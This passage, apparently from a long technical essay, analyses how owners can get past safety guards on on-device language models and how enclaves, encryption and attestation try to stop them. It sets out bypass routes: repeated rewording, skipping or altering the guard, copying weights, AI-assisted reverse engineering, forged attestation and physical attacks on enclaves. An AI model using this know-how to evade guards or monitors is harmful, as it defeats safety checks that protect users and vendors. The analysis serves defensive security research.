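If each try is independent, the owner's chance of getting at least one rewording past the guard is 46 percent after ten tries and 95 percent after fifty. At 135 milliseconds per check, fifty tries take about seven seconds. If the guard missed only 1 percent of rewordings, a 95 percent chance would take about 300 tries, or 40 seconds. The owner would probably need more tries in practice, because a guard that catches one wording of a request will often catch another. The wording also has to get a useful answer from the model. A server could lock the account after ten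 refusals, but a phone can't enforce that limit against an owner who has copied the guard to another machine.

### Once someone has copied the weights

On Anderson's shared computer, users worked with a protected file only through the machine that checked each reference. If a contractor managed to steal one flight plan, the monitor still protected the other files and any later version of the plan.

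A model is valuable for the answers it can compute, including answers to prompts nobody has thought of yet. Reading the weights once therefore gives the user as much as permission to run the model on every possible prompt, because the user can then run it without going through the monitor. The vendor can't simply forbid reading the weights, because the program that runs the model has to read them, and that program runs on a phone the owner controls.

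Chromium's security guidelines describe hiding a model's weights or predictions from people using Chrome as "not feasible on the client devices where Chrome runs". The guidelines' main goals are to stop attackers from running their own code and to stop one website from accessing a user's information on another. Both are meant to protect the user, so by those goals, an owner who runs Chrome's model without its safety checks has not broken Chrome's security.

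Apple appears to make a similar distinction. Agyemang and colleagues reported that one of Apple's models crashed any program that loaded it. Apple replied that the crash affected only the user's own program and did not cross a security boundary. The researchers did not report the missing check on weights, because exploiting it requires administrative control of the device.

### Encrypting the model

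A vendor can encrypt the weights to make them harder to copy. iPhone app developers can do this with a build setting, according to Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App*. Many developers do not encrypt their models. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) found that 1,468 of 46,753 Android apps had their own models, and that 602 of those 1,468 apps (41 percent) stored the models unencrypted.

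The phone has to decrypt a model before running it, and *TZ-LLM* points out that an attacker who controls the operating system can then read the weights from memory. Sun and colleagues reported extracting models from 66 percent of the apps that encrypted them. They called their method unsophisticated and said someone knowledgeable but not extremely skilled could carry it out.

Apple's encryption held up better in a more recent test. In *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, security consultant Pastuszak (2026) describes trying to recover the key to an encrypted model in an iPhone app. The attempt failed because Apple had heavily disguised the software that fetches and stores the key. The encryption protected the file from copying in this test, but Pastuszak controlled the running app and could still use it to send chosen inputs to the model.

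Vendors also encrypt guards. In July 2025, a developer called BlueFalconHD published a repository of decrypted safety filters from Apple's models. Hacker News Highlights' *7.7.25* (2025) lists it among the top posts of 7 July. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of open design, a guard should work just as well after it is published. This is difficult for a list of forbidden words, because anyone who reads the list knows which words to avoid.

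### The owner's cost is the cost of the cheapest route

An owner needs only one way past the guard. Suppose a vendor has hired testers to estimate how many hours a skilled owner would need for each route. The vendor then spends a year protecting the guard's code, and another year encrypting the weights. The numbers here are invented:

| Route | Hours at first | After protecting the guard | After also encrypting the weights |
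|---|---|---|---|
| Find a wording that passes the guard | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Skip the call to the guard | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Alter the guard | 30 | 300 | 300 |
| Copy the weights into another program | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| **Cheapest route** | **6** | **6** | **10** |

Making one route slower delays the owner only up to the point where another route becomes faster. The first year's work made two routes ten times harder, but the owner still needed only six hours, because copying the weights was already the fastest route. The second year's work added 54 hours to copying, but the owner needed only four more hours, because finding a wording that gets past the filter was then fastest.

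A wording that passes the guard may work for only one request, but an owner who copies the weights can use them for any number of requests. If every new request took another ten hours of rewording, ten requests would take 100 hours, and copying the weights in 60 would again be the better choice. Encrypting the weights therefore adds only four hours of work for an owner with one request but 54 hours for an owner with ten, so it is most useful against someone who wants to use the model every day.

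This differs from ordinary defence in depth, in which an attacker has to get through several barriers one after another, such as a fence and then a lock. An owner who copies the weights does not have to get through any of the barriers around the guard.

#### One person's break

The hours in the table apply only to the first person to bypass the filter. Suppose that person takes six hours to copy the weights and package them with a program that runs them, and 10,000 other people then spend ten minutes each installing the package. Averaged over everyone, the six hours add about two seconds per person. If the vendor made the first bypass take 600 hours, a hundred times as long, the average would rise from about 10 minutes to less than 14. The first person is also unlikely to be typical, because only one of millions of owners needs to have the skill and a free month.

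Attacks are easier to share because vendors put the same model files on many devices. Someone who works out how to defeat or alter a model on one device has done it for the others that use the same file. Sun and colleagues found one encrypted model, which checks whether a camera is looking at a live face, in 81 different apps. Just 18 of the models they extracted appeared across 347 apps. Agyemang and colleagues compared 22 model files from an iPad system image with their iPhone counterparts and found that every pair was identical.

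A vendor can release an update that stops an altered guard from working, and owners who want the update's other improvements then have to find a new way to get around the guard. An update has no effect on weights that people have already copied to their own computers.

### Copy protection, anti-cheat and scanning

For decades, companies have tried to enforce rules against the owners of devices. Film studios sold encrypted DVDs and allowed only approved players to have the keys, so every customer's player contained a key. In 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two anonymous collaborators published DeCSS, a program that could decrypt the discs. They had a key from a software player whose makers had hidden it badly. The studios could not change the encryption on discs and players that people already owned, so one company's mistake exposed all the studios' films.

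Copy protection on games has fared somewhat better because it doesn't need to last as long. Publishers earn much of their money soon after release, so protection that lasts a few months may pay for itself. A guard could benefit from a similar delay if the guarded model is better than anything else the owner could run. The delay would help much less if equally good models are already available without a guard.

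*Anti-cheat* software looks for programs that help players cheat in online games. Riot Games' Vanguard, for example, runs with very high privileges in the kernel of the player's computer and starts when the computer does. Some cheaters responded with extra hardware that copies the game's memory to a second computer, where the anti-cheat software isn't running. Game companies still have a strong defence because the match takes place on their servers, so they can ban an account or avoid sending a player's computer the position of an opponent the player shouldn't be able to see. The vendor of an offline model doesn't have this defence, because it has already sent the owner everything needed to run the model.

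*Client-side scanning* means searching the files on a person's own device for forbidden material. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to check iPhones for illegal images, then delayed it after widespread objections, as Light Blue Touchpaper's *Bugs in our pockets?* (2021) recounts. Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer had extracted the image-matching program from Apple's released software, and others soon produced unrelated pictures that it treated as a match. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in our pockets*, report that Apple seems to have dropped the most ambitious parts of the plan. (This Anderson is Ross Anderson of Cambridge, not the author of the 1972 study.)

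Abelson and colleagues distinguish client-side scanning, which "acts against the user", from antivirus software and ad blockers, which also inspect the contents of a device but do so to protect the user. They argue that people who know how a scanner works can evade it, whether it compares images with a known list or uses a trained model. A company that scans on its own servers can keep its model private and compare material across many accounts, but it gives up both advantages when it moves the scanner to the customer's phone.

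A prompt guard does both kinds of job. When it blocks hostile text in an email, it works like antivirus software, and the owner has good reason to keep it. When it blocks the owner's own question, it works against the owner, as Apple's scanner would have. Abelson and colleagues object mainly to surveillance, so a guard that blocks a prompt without reporting it to anyone may not provoke the public anger that stopped Apple's plan. But the technical problem is the same, because the person with a reason to defeat the software has a copy of it.

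### Can a program hide how it works?

Vendors often use *obfuscation*, which scrambles a program's code so that people who have a copy can't easily work out what it does. If obfuscation worked perfectly, a vendor could merge the guard and the model into one scrambled program that takes a prompt and returns either an answer or a refusal. The owner could copy the program but couldn't separate the model from the guard.

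In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program. By their standard, the scrambled code should reveal nothing that a person couldn't learn by running the program and looking at its output. Their counterexample begins with two programs:

1. The first returns a secret answer if its input is a certain secret number, perhaps a hundred digits long. For any other input it returns 0.
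2. The second takes a program as its input and runs that program on the secret number. It returns 1 if the secret answer comes out, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can only run the first program has practically no chance of guessing the number, so they can't tell it from a program that always returns 0. Someone with the code can give it to the second program and get a 1. This works however thoroughly the code has been scrambled, because scrambled code still runs. Someone with the code can therefore learn something that they couldn't learn by only running the program. The researchers then combined the two programs into one that no method can obfuscate.

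The proof shows that no method can hide the workings of every program, but it relies on programs designed to reveal their secrets. It leaves open whether someone could hide the workings of a particular guard.

The same paper proposed a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two programs are the same size and always give the same output for the same input, nobody should be able to tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Garg, Gentry and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2013, and in 2020 Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to do it using assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years.

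Whether this could protect a guarded model depends on whether there is a second program of the same size that gives exactly the same answers and refusals but has never contained the forbidden knowledge, such as instructions for a poison. If one exists, nobody could extract the instructions from a scrambled version of the guarded model, because success would reveal which of the two programs had been scrambled. Nobody knows how to show that such a program exists for a real language model. The constructions in these papers are also far too slow for a program with billions of weights. Even if they were fast enough, the owner could still test as many prompts as they liked, since a useful program has to run when its owner asks it to.

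The obfuscation that vendors use has no such proof. It slows reverse engineering, as Pastuszak found, and its value depends on how much an hour of that work costs.

### AI has made reverse engineering cheaper

Reverse engineering has recently become easier, at least for some kinds of program. Hobbyists have long rebuilt the source code of old video games from the finished programs, a process called *decompilation*. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that AI now easily does work that used to be extremely difficult and slow. *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) reports that coding models have made it much easier to take games apart and move them to other machines. The closure of a large decompilation site is more limited evidence, because the site's complaint was partly social. It blamed AI for breaking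 the "community aspect" of the work, according to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026).

AI is less dependable when nobody can easily check its answers. *Decoding What iOS Location Services Send to Apple* (2026) tested two AI systems, Claude and Codex, on Apple's code and found their direct analysis too unreliable for forensic work. The researchers then had Claude write a tool to extract the information they wanted. They tested the tool on programs whose contents they already knew and required its output to match exactly. This took much less effort than doing the whole job by hand.

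An owner trying to remove a guard is in a fairly good position to use AI in this way, because an AI agent can easily check by itself whether the model now answers a prompt that the guard used to block, and keep trying if it doesn't. If AI cuts the hours for every route in the earlier table by the same proportion, the easiest route stays the same and the owner's hours fall by that proportion. A vendor can also use AI to find weaknesses before release, but it has to fix every easy route, because the owner needs only one.

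### Using a different model

An owner may have no reason to attack the guard, because they could use a model without one. Many *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, run on a phone or laptop. In the invented example, installing one might take half an hour, less than any figure in the table.

Some of the models that Nakka and colleagues ran on phones seldom refused harmful prompts when the guard was off, even allowing for the researchers' rough count. An owner who wants such a model can easily find one.

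A guard can stop the device's owner only from doing things that the guarded model does better than the best unguarded substitute. For a phone model with about 3 billion parameters, that may be very little. Someone with a powerful desktop computer, or the money to rent one, can use a much larger model. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of other open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight models are months behind the strongest closed ones, but a model small enough to fit on a phone is much further behind.

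The guard matters more if the guarded model has an ability that its substitutes lack. For example, a company might train a small model on its own unpublished laboratory records and give it to customers for offline use. The customers could not download the same knowledge elsewhere. A company in this position has the most reason to want protection from the device's owner, who also has the most reason to break the guard.

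### What friction is worth

Most phone owners are not attackers, and most of those who might try a forbidden question won't spend six hours on it. A filter that stops someone acting on a dare or in anger does some good, even if they could have removed it in an afternoon. An early refusal might be enough to make the curious user in Nakka and colleagues' scenario give up. For such people, Saltzer and Schroeder's work factor is a better standard than perfection, because the filter only has to take more effort to bypass than the answer is worth to them.

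The law also discourages copying somewhat. A company that built a product on weights copied from Apple's phones would risk a lawsuit, so copied models are more likely to circulate among hobbyists than to be sold commercially. The legal risk does little to stop an individual who keeps the copying secret.

Locked devices add more work, particularly for people who copy someone else's method. If an altered guard works only on a jailbroken phone, every follower has to jailbreak their own phone first. Suppose this takes five hours instead of the ten minutes in the earlier example. The 10,000 followers would then need 50,000 hours in total instead of about 1,700, and many would give up. A vendor that wants to slow the spread of an attack should therefore care more about how much work each follower must do than how much the first attacker must do. But the lock hinders only attacks that change the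 phone itself. If the first attacker extracts the weights, the followers can run them on an ordinary laptop without jailbreaking their phones. This is why some designers want hardware that keeps the weights from the owner, and others want training that leaves a model safe even after someone tampers with it.

Friction is least useful against the few people a vendor may worry about most. Someone who seriously intends to hurt others has a stronger reason to keep trying than someone who is curious, and may need only one answer. A guard that stops 99 percent of the people who try a forbidden question could still stop none of those who would act on the answer. To judge the guard, a vendor therefore needs to know who gets past it as well as what share of users it stops.

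Some people use a phone or tablet they don't administer. A school may manage its students' tablets, or a parent may hold the passcode that controls what a child can install. The student can still take the tablet home and try to open it, so Anderson's assumption about physical security does not hold. But the student can't change the settings or install another chat app without first defeating the operating system's protections, which is much the same position as the Air Force's malicious user. A guard is more likely to work on a managed tablet than on a laptop the student owns, though a student who has both could use the laptop instead.

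## Putting the guard and the model in an enclave

Encrypting a model's weights only protects them until the phone decrypts them, so a vendor also needs a place on the phone that the owner can't read. An *enclave*, also called a *trusted execution environment*, is a region of the processor and memory that the device's ordinary operating system cannot read or change. Phones already use enclaves to recognise faces and to play copy-protected films. A vendor could run the guard and the model inside one, and release the key to the weights only if the enclave's program includes the guard. Of the available designs, this one comes closest to meeting Anderson's requirements when the attacker is the phone's owner, but each published system implements only part of it.

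### From the encrypted file to the answer

*Amulet* (2025), a system for protecting models on users' devices, already follows much of this procedure. The device downloads an encrypted model, its enclave proves to the provider that it is genuine, and the key then goes straight into the enclave. With a guard added, there are five steps:

1. *Measurement.* The hardware computes a hash of the program as it loads into the enclave. The program should include the guard's code, weights and threshold as well as the code that runs the model, so that changing any of them would change the hash. This step serves tamper resistance.
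2. *Attestation.* The hardware signs a statement containing the hash, using a key that ordinary software can't read. The vendor's server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it approved. The statement also includes a random number from the server, so the owner can't reuse an old one. This step serves tamper resistance too, and it makes verification worthwhile, because the vendor knows the phone is running the program its engineers analysed.
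3. *Key release.* The server sends the key in a form that only this enclave can read. A program without the guard has a different hash and gets no key. This step serves complete mediation, because it stops the owner from running the weights in another program.
4. *Inference.* The enclave decrypts the weights in its own memory. The guard reads each prompt and either refuses it or passes it to the model. This is complete mediation in the ordinary sense of checking every use.
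5. *Output.* The guard can check the answer before the enclave releases it. Only the text leaves. The guard's scores and the model's working memory stay inside, where they can't help the owner find a better wording. This step also serves complete mediation.

The third step works only if the guard is part of the measured program. If the guard stayed in the chat app and only the model went into the enclave, the owner could write another app that sent prompts straight to the enclave. The weights would still be secret, but nothing would check the prompts.

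The enclave improves verifiability mainly by reducing how much has to be verified. A flaw in Android no longer exposes the weights, so Android drops out of the trusted computing base. The chip, its built-in software, the vendor's server and everything inside the enclave remain in it. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) use an enclave to protect traffic between AI agents and model providers. They point out that attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is harmless. Somebody still has to examine the source code, build the program from it and check that its hash matches the attested one.

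An enclave can also limit how often an owner tests prompts against the guard. If the vendor encrypts the guard's weights as well, the owner can test prompts only through the enclave, which could stop answering after ten refusals a day. Fifty failed tries would then take five days instead of a few seconds. But the enclave has to store the count, and an owner who can restore an older copy of the stored data can reset it. Xie and colleagues warn about this kind of rollback for any enclave that saves its state. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a design that adds rollback protection, a trusted clock and a way to move enclaves between machines in about 750 lines of code. A strict limit would also lock out people whose harmless questions the guard keeps refusing.

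### TZ-LLM: a whole model inside TrustZone

*TZ-LLM*, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University presented at EuroSys 2026, runs entire language models in the kind of enclave that phones already have. Arm's *TrustZone* divides a device into a normal world, which runs an operating system such as Android and its apps, and a secure world, which runs a much smaller operating system and a few trusted programs. The hardware stops the normal world from reading the secure world's memory. Manufacturers have mostly used the secure world for small jobs such as storing keys, whereas a language model needs gigabytes of memory and, to run at a reasonable speed, the NPU.

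#### Finding the memory

TrustZone can protect only eight regions of memory, each a single unbroken block. An 8-bit version of Llama-3-8B fills about 8 gigabytes, and phones have at most 24. Keeping that much memory permanently reserved slows other programs. *FlexServe*, which describes another system for running models in a phone's enclave, reports that reserving 8 gigabytes slowed a database running alongside from about 1,546 transactions a second to 883.

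The alternative is to take the memory only when somebody sends a prompt, but then the phone has to move other programs' data to clear an unbroken block. On the *TZ-LLM* test board, this took up to 4.2 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model. Starting the software took another 2.3 seconds, and decrypting the weights took 0.9. Including the time to read the file, it took 11.6 seconds before the model could start processing the prompt.

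The researchers hid much of this delay by overlapping loading with computation. A model computes its layers in a fixed order, so the system can load weights before they are needed. While the model computes one layer, the system clears memory for the next layers, reads their weights from storage and decrypts them. Suppose a model has ten layers, and each takes 0.3 seconds to load and 0.4 to compute. Loading and then computing each layer in turn would take 7 seconds. If loading and computing don't compete for the same hardware, overlapping them takes 4.3 seconds, because only the first layer's loading time adds to the total.

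After an answer, the system releases memory starting with the last layer. If the phone has enough memory, the system keeps the first few layers loaded so the next prompt can start sooner. Releasing memory from one end also keeps the remaining block contiguous.

#### Sharing the accelerator

Without the NPU, the test board needed 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt with Llama-3-8B. The NPU made reading the prompt 12.5 times as fast, but writing the answer only 1.3 times as fast. The secure world could use the NPU if it had its own copy of the driver, but the driver and the parts of Linux it relies on come to about 60,000 lines of code. Each switch of the NPU between two full drivers also took 32 milliseconds, because the new driver had to start from scratch.

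The design therefore splits the driver. The ordinary driver in the normal world still schedules jobs and manages the NPU's power. A second driver of about 1,000 lines, in the secure world, does only what is needed to keep the weights secret. When the model's turn comes, the secure driver blocks the normal world's access to the NPU, waits for any ordinary job to finish, and only then lets the NPU read secure memory. It also checks each job's number, so a hostile operating system can't repeat jobs or change their order.

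The driver is a good practical example of Anderson's third requirement, since somebody could plausibly check its 1,000 lines by hand. The secure operating system adds 17,000 lines, of which the researchers had to write only about 110. However, the trusted program also contains llama.cpp, the software that runs the model, and a flaw there could expose the weights too. The whole enclave is therefore much harder to verify than the driver alone.

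#### What the protection costs in speed

The researchers tested four 8-bit models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on a board with a phone-style processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. They compared the system with a simple enclave version that lacked the overlapping and the NPU, and with two unprotected versions. The ranges cover different models and tasks.

| Compared with | Wait for the first token | Writing speed after that |
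|---|---|---|
| Simple enclave version | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% faster |
| Unprotected, loading weights from storage for each prompt | 5.2–28.3% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| Unprotected, weights already in memory | 8.1–21.2% longer on tasks with long prompts; overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times on short chats | 1.3–4.9% slower |

The slowdown was greatest for medium-length prompts. At 128 tokens, the wait was 22.2 to 55.3 percent longer than for the unprotected version that loads from storage, because the computation was too short to overlap with all the decryption and memory work. Other programs ran up to 6.7 percent slower while the model was starting.

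Despite these percentage reductions, a large model would still feel slow. The simple version needed about 176 seconds to load Llama-3-8B and process a 512-token prompt. Even the largest reduction measured with fixed-length prompts, 91.1 percent, would leave a wait of about 16 seconds. The smaller models are more realistic for a phone.

#### No guard, and no defence against an opened case

*TZ-LLM* protects the secrecy of the weights but contains no guard, so a program in the normal world can send the model any prompt. A guard could go inside the trusted program, in front of the model. One as small as LiteLMGuard would add little memory use or delay, judging by its tests outside an enclave. The phone already stores the model's key in encrypted form, and the secure operating system decrypts it only for the program that runs the model. If that program included the guard, nothing else on the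 phone could use the weights.

The system also isn't designed to stop physical attacks or *side channels*, clues such as timing or power use that reveal what a chip is computing. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so someone who can read the memory chips can read the weights. The researchers leave this problem to future hardware. That is reasonable if the attacker is a malicious app, but an owner who attacks the system can open the phone.

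Other designs avoid the memory and NPU problems by keeping only part of the work in the enclave. *Amulet* scrambles the model's weights inside the enclave, lets the ordinary graphics processor compute with them, and unscrambles the results inside the enclave. According to the *TZ-LLM* paper, many designs that rely on scrambling don't work with quantized models, which rules them out for most phones.

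### Arm's newer architecture

Arm's *Confidential Compute Architecture* (CCA) removes several of TrustZone's limits. It lets a device create *realms*, virtual machines whose memory the ordinary operating system can't read. A realm can take memory in small pieces as needed, and it comes with attestation. CCA may also open enclaves to more developers. In TrustZone, firmware manufacturers install a fixed set of trusted programs (Kuhne, Sridhara et al., 2026). Islet, an open-source project, is extending Android so that code from ordinary apps can run in a realm.

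*An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model's provider uses attestation to decide whether to send the model to a phone. A verifier that both sides trust publishes a realm image, which contains an operating system and the software to run the model. The phone starts a realm from this image. The realm opens an encrypted connection to the provider and sends an attestation report, and the provider sends the model only if the report matches the published image. If the image included a guard, the provider could refuse to send the model to any realm without one.

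The evaluation covered eight models, the largest with 1.1 billion parameters. Running a model in a realm took 17 to 22 percent more processor instructions than running it in an ordinary virtual machine. No chip with CCA was on sale, so these figures come from a simulator, which counts instructions accurately but can't measure time.

That was still true a year later, when *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) used a small computer board adapted to imitate CCA. It put an AI agent and its language model in separate realms, which communicated through memory that the ordinary operating system couldn't read. This took less than 5.15 percent longer than running them as ordinary processes. The percentage is low partly because the board was so slow that one chat request to Llama-3.2-1B took 278 seconds without protection and 290 with it. The researchers expect real phones to be much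 faster, and a planned extension to CCA should let realms use an NPU. For now, according to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a realm's attestation covers work on the main processor but not the memory of a separate graphics card.

CCA's effect on verifiability is mixed. The firmware that separates realms has about 27,000 lines of code, and users no longer have to trust the *hypervisor* (the program that manages virtual machines), which has about 300,000. Researchers have formally verified parts of the firmware. But each realm contains a complete operating system, and a flaw in it could let a malicious prompt reach the weights. A vendor could limit the damage by putting the guard in one realm with very little other software and the model in another that accepts prompts only from the guard. AgenTEE's connection between realms would suit this arrangement, though AgenTEE didn't test a guard.

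### Proving that a guard ran

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, did put a guard in an enclave, but on a server. They wanted to help people who use an AI agent that a stranger runs online. The stranger may advertise a guard and then skip it to save money, or run a weaker version. Their protocol lets the user check:

1. The developer puts a public guard in a wrapper program that handles everything going into and out of the agent.
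2. The enclave measures the wrapper. The developer then loads the private agent into it, so nobody else has to see how the agent works.
3. The user sends a request, and the agent answers under the guard's control.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing the wrapper's hash and a hash of the request and answer together.
5. The user computes the same hashes from the public code and the conversation, and checks the signature.

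The researchers simulated cheating by changing a line of the guard's code ten times, a byte of the signed statement a hundred times and the answer a hundred times. The check caught every case. Running in the enclave made the guards and the agent's responses 25 to 38 percent slower. Producing the statement took about another 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The server cost 18.5 times as much, at $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, mainly because the enclave has to keep all its software in memory and so needs a bigger machine.

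Jin and colleagues warn that proving a guard ran does not prove safety. The guard may make mistakes, and since its code is public, a dishonest developer can practise against it until the agent's bad advice gets through. The user would then receive a harmful answer with a valid proof. In their tests, the wrapper sent text to a copy of Llama Guard 3 on an outside company's servers, so the proof covered the instruction to consult that model but not the weights that produced the verdict. On a phone, the guard's weights would have to be inside the enclave for the proof to cover them.

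#### The owner and the vendor change places

| | Agent on a server | Guarded model on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Who might want to skip the guard | The agent's developer | The phone's owner |
| Who wants to know that it runs | The user | The vendor |
| What depends on the check | Whether the user trusts the answer | Whether the enclave gets the key |
| When the check happens | With every answer | Before the model first runs |

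A user can ignore an answer that comes without a valid proof, but a vendor can't make an owner ignore an answer the owner wants, so it has to act earlier by withholding the key. With this approach, the phone doesn't need to sign a statement for every answer, which saves the extra 100 milliseconds. The vendor also doesn't have to publish the guard, since it already knows which hash to expect.

#### Who checks a phone that is offline?

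In the simplest design, the vendor's server checks the phone once, during installation. The enclave then encrypts the key so that only the same program on the same chip can recover it, and the phone never has to connect again. From then on, the verifier is the phone's own hardware, which belongs to the person it restrains. The hardware releases the key only if the program's hash is correct.

In *Tessera*, Naskar (2026) proposes hardware that could do this without a server check. The developer encrypts the model's key for one particular device, together with a hash of the app's signing certificate. When the app loads the model, the device's secure hardware recovers the key, checks that the app has the right certificate, and passes the key to a circuit between the memory and the NPU. The circuit decrypts the weights on their way into the NPU, so main memory never contains a readable copy. Nobody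 has made such a chip yet, but Naskar's calculations suggest it would reduce memory speed by only 1.6 percent.

Checking the certificate is too weak for a guard, though. The certificate identifies the app's publisher, so an old version with a flawed guard may have the same certificate as the current one. The hardware would need to check the hash of the exact program.

Even then, a vendor that finds a flaw in the guard can't take the key back from a phone that stays offline. The vendor could make the key expire after, say, thirty days, which would require a clock that the owner can't turn back. The phone would also have to connect once a month, and someone who bought it for a remote field station might lose access to the model when they needed it.

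### A reference monitor for AI agents

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) claim complete mediation for the "attested reference monitor" they describe in *KNOX*. Their system is for regulators who want to test AI agents before companies release them, and it runs on Intel and Nvidia server hardware. A planning model first turns the user's request into an ordered list of the *tool calls* the agent should make, such as reading an email and then sending a reply. The monitor compares each call the agent attempts with the next one on the list and blocks it if the two differ. The list is almost an access matrix, except that the system writes a new one for each request. In tests, the monitor stopped every unauthorised tool call.

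But a tool can take actions inside its own program that don't pass through the monitor. In a test with 100 forbidden system operations, the monitor alone prevented 74 percent. It stopped all of the operations that passed through it but only 48 percent of those that came from inside a tool. The monitor and the operating system's own restrictions together prevented all 100. An enclave can protect a monitor from tampering, but some actions can still bypass the monitor.

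KNOX also checks whether an agent's disclosures of personal data comply with privacy law. An exact comparison can't settle that, so a language model judges each case. The judge blocked every violation by two of the three agents and 81.8 percent of those by the third. It also blocked 4 to 10 percent of permitted disclosures. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the judge's accuracy but did not prove it. For an ordinary chatbot, they would replace the list of tool calls with a judge of inputs and outputs. A prompt filter would therefore lose KNOX's exact comparisons and depend on a fallible judgment about language.

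They also report that the hardware's signed statement describes the enclave as it was at launch, but KNOX sets some restrictions later, for each request. The statement alone therefore doesn't show that those restrictions are in place. A guard could easily have the same gap. If it reads its threshold from a settings file after the hardware has measured the program, an owner could change the file and still pass attestation. The threshold should be part of the measured program, or the program should contain the file's correct hash and not start unless the file matches.

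### Physical attacks

Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, sort attackers by their access: some can only send inputs, some control the operating system, some physically have the device, and some have a laboratory that can take chips apart. Enclaves protect mainly against those who control the operating system. A phone's owner already has the device, but the threat models of most of the enclave systems exclude physical attacks.

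| System | Includes a guard? | Tested on | Physical attacks it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TZ-LLM* | No | Board with a phone-style processor | None |
| Abdollahi and colleagues, 2025 | No | Simulator | None |
| Abdollahi and colleagues, AgenTEE | No | Board imitating CCA | None |
| Jin and colleagues | Yes | Amazon server | None claimed; they trust the cloud company |
| Duddu and colleagues | Yes | Intel and Nvidia server | None |
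| Naskar | No | Measurements on existing computers; no chip made | Reading the memory, but not opening the processor or disturbing its power |

In 2025, researchers published several practical attacks on server enclaves, including WireTap, Battering RAM and *TEE.fail*. All three used a small device placed between the processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reports that the first two worked only with an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works with the newer type and so affects the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD. TEE.fail also defeats attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) repeats a description of TEE.fail as cheap, simple and complete in three minutes, though the attacker must also have taken over the operating system. A machine's owner can often both attach the device and take over the operating system.

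*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks to the way current server enclaves encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same, and an attacker can exploit the repetition. Only new processors can fix this. An earlier Intel enclave for consumer computers resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write, but Intel has since dropped it from consumer devices.

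*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only method for extracting a root secret from a family of AMD server chips. The chip uses this secret to derive the key that signs its attestations. Anyone with that signing key can forge an attestation that the approved program is running. If a vendor's server accepted the forgery, it would send the model's key to a program with no guard.

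#### Do these attacks reach phones?

The published attacks that use a device in the memory slot don't carry over directly to phones. They were built for servers with removable memory modules, while phone makers solder the memory in place, often on top of the processor. Attaching anything to it takes more skill and may destroy the phone. But TrustZone leaves memory unencrypted, so an attacker who did connect to it would not have to defeat any encryption. Naskar cites well-documented attacks on the memory of consumer hardware. Oesch and colleagues also cite CLKSCREW, an older attack that broke TrustZone on a particular device by misusing the processor's power controls, which software can reach. They conclude that nobody should assume an enclave will resist someone who has captured the device, and that anyone who claims it will should specify which physical attacks they tested.

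*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. Anderson assumed this too, and cloud companies can still meet that assumption with locks and staff.

The number of phones makes the problem worse. A vendor can give every phone a different key, but all the keys unlock the same weights, so one successful attack on any phone releases the model for everyone. If the vendor's server accepts many kinds of chip, an attacker can buy whichever is easiest to break. A vendor with an especially valuable model might accept only a few recent chips, but this would exclude most customers.

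### When the weights are already public

Attestation gives the vendor power over the owner only because the owner needs the key. If the same weights are available on a public website, the owner can download them and run them on a laptop instead, however secure the phone's enclave is. *TZ-LLM* and AgenTEE demonstrated their protection with versions of Llama, Qwen and other models that anyone can download. These models are suitable for measuring speed, but a vendor that shipped them would get no control over owners from the enclave.

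The same is true after a leak, whether it comes from a compromised phone, a careless employee or the vendor's own servers. The vendor can release a new model under a new key, which protects whatever the new model does better than the leaked one.

Many private models are public models with extra training. Oesch and colleagues describe research in which attackers used the public original to defeat systems that shielded only part of the private version. Shielding the whole model avoids that attack, but the enclave protects only what the extra training added, because an owner can use the public original for everything else.

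An owner could also send the enclave many prompts and train another model on the answers. This is the only way of copying the model that the guard even partly restricts, because the new model learns only from answers that the guard allowed.

### Whose phone is it?

An owner can reasonably object to hardware that keeps secrets from them on a device they paid for. Naskar describes Tessera as digital rights management, the term for copy protection on films and games. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using enclaves to license a model to one device, so the buyer couldn't move it to another. Governments may also be interested, since *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists enclaves among the hardware that could support rules on AI. Once phones can enforce a vendor's conditions against their owners, the vendor could do more than block dangerous prompts. It could also block criticism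 of its products, or push people to buy its next model by switching off the one they depend on.

Privacy is a more immediate concern, because an owner can't look inside the enclave to see what it does with their prompts. In the CCA designs, the realm has its own encrypted connection to the provider, which the owner can cut but can't read. Independent researchers could still test a guard by sending it prompts, but they couldn't examine its files the way Agyemang and colleagues examined those of Apple's models.

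The enclave also leaves less memory for everything else on the device. Naskar gives the example of an 8-gigabyte phone with 2 gigabytes permanently reserved for an enclave.

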